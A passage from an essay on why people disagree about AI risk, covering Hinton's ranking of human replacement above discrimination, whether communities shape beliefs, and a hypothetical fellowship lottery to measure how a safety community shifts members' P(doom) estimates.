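Priorities can depend on forecasts, though. Silva and Oduro quote Hinton as calling the replacement of humans by smarter digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". One critic might reject that ranking because he disagrees with Hinton about AI's abilities and thinks such an intelligence is nowhere near. Another might accept that it is coming soon but still put discrimination first, because people are suffering from it now.

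A good objection to treating community and belief as separate is that people learn what to believe from the people around them. This could help explain why company researchers and academics differed over self-improving AI in Field and colleagues' interviews. Even two communities that began with identical forecasts could come to disagree this way. But people also choose communities that suit their beliefs, so a difference between the two fields wouldn't show whether the community or the belief came first.

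A survey could at least show whether co-authors agree with each other more than strangers do, by putting the six questions from the first section to the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network. If they don't, the communities would be groups of collaborators but not camps of opinion. If they do, the next step would be to follow people over time, starting before they join a community.

A safety fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery. Suppose applicants start with an average P(doom) of 20%, compared with 5% among other AI researchers, and a year later the winners average 26% and the losers 21%. The fellowship would have added about 5 points to an existing gap of 15. The community could still have caused some of that earlier gap, since many applicants will have spent years reading its forums. The losers may also keep reading them, in which case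 5 points would understate the community's effect on its members' beliefs.
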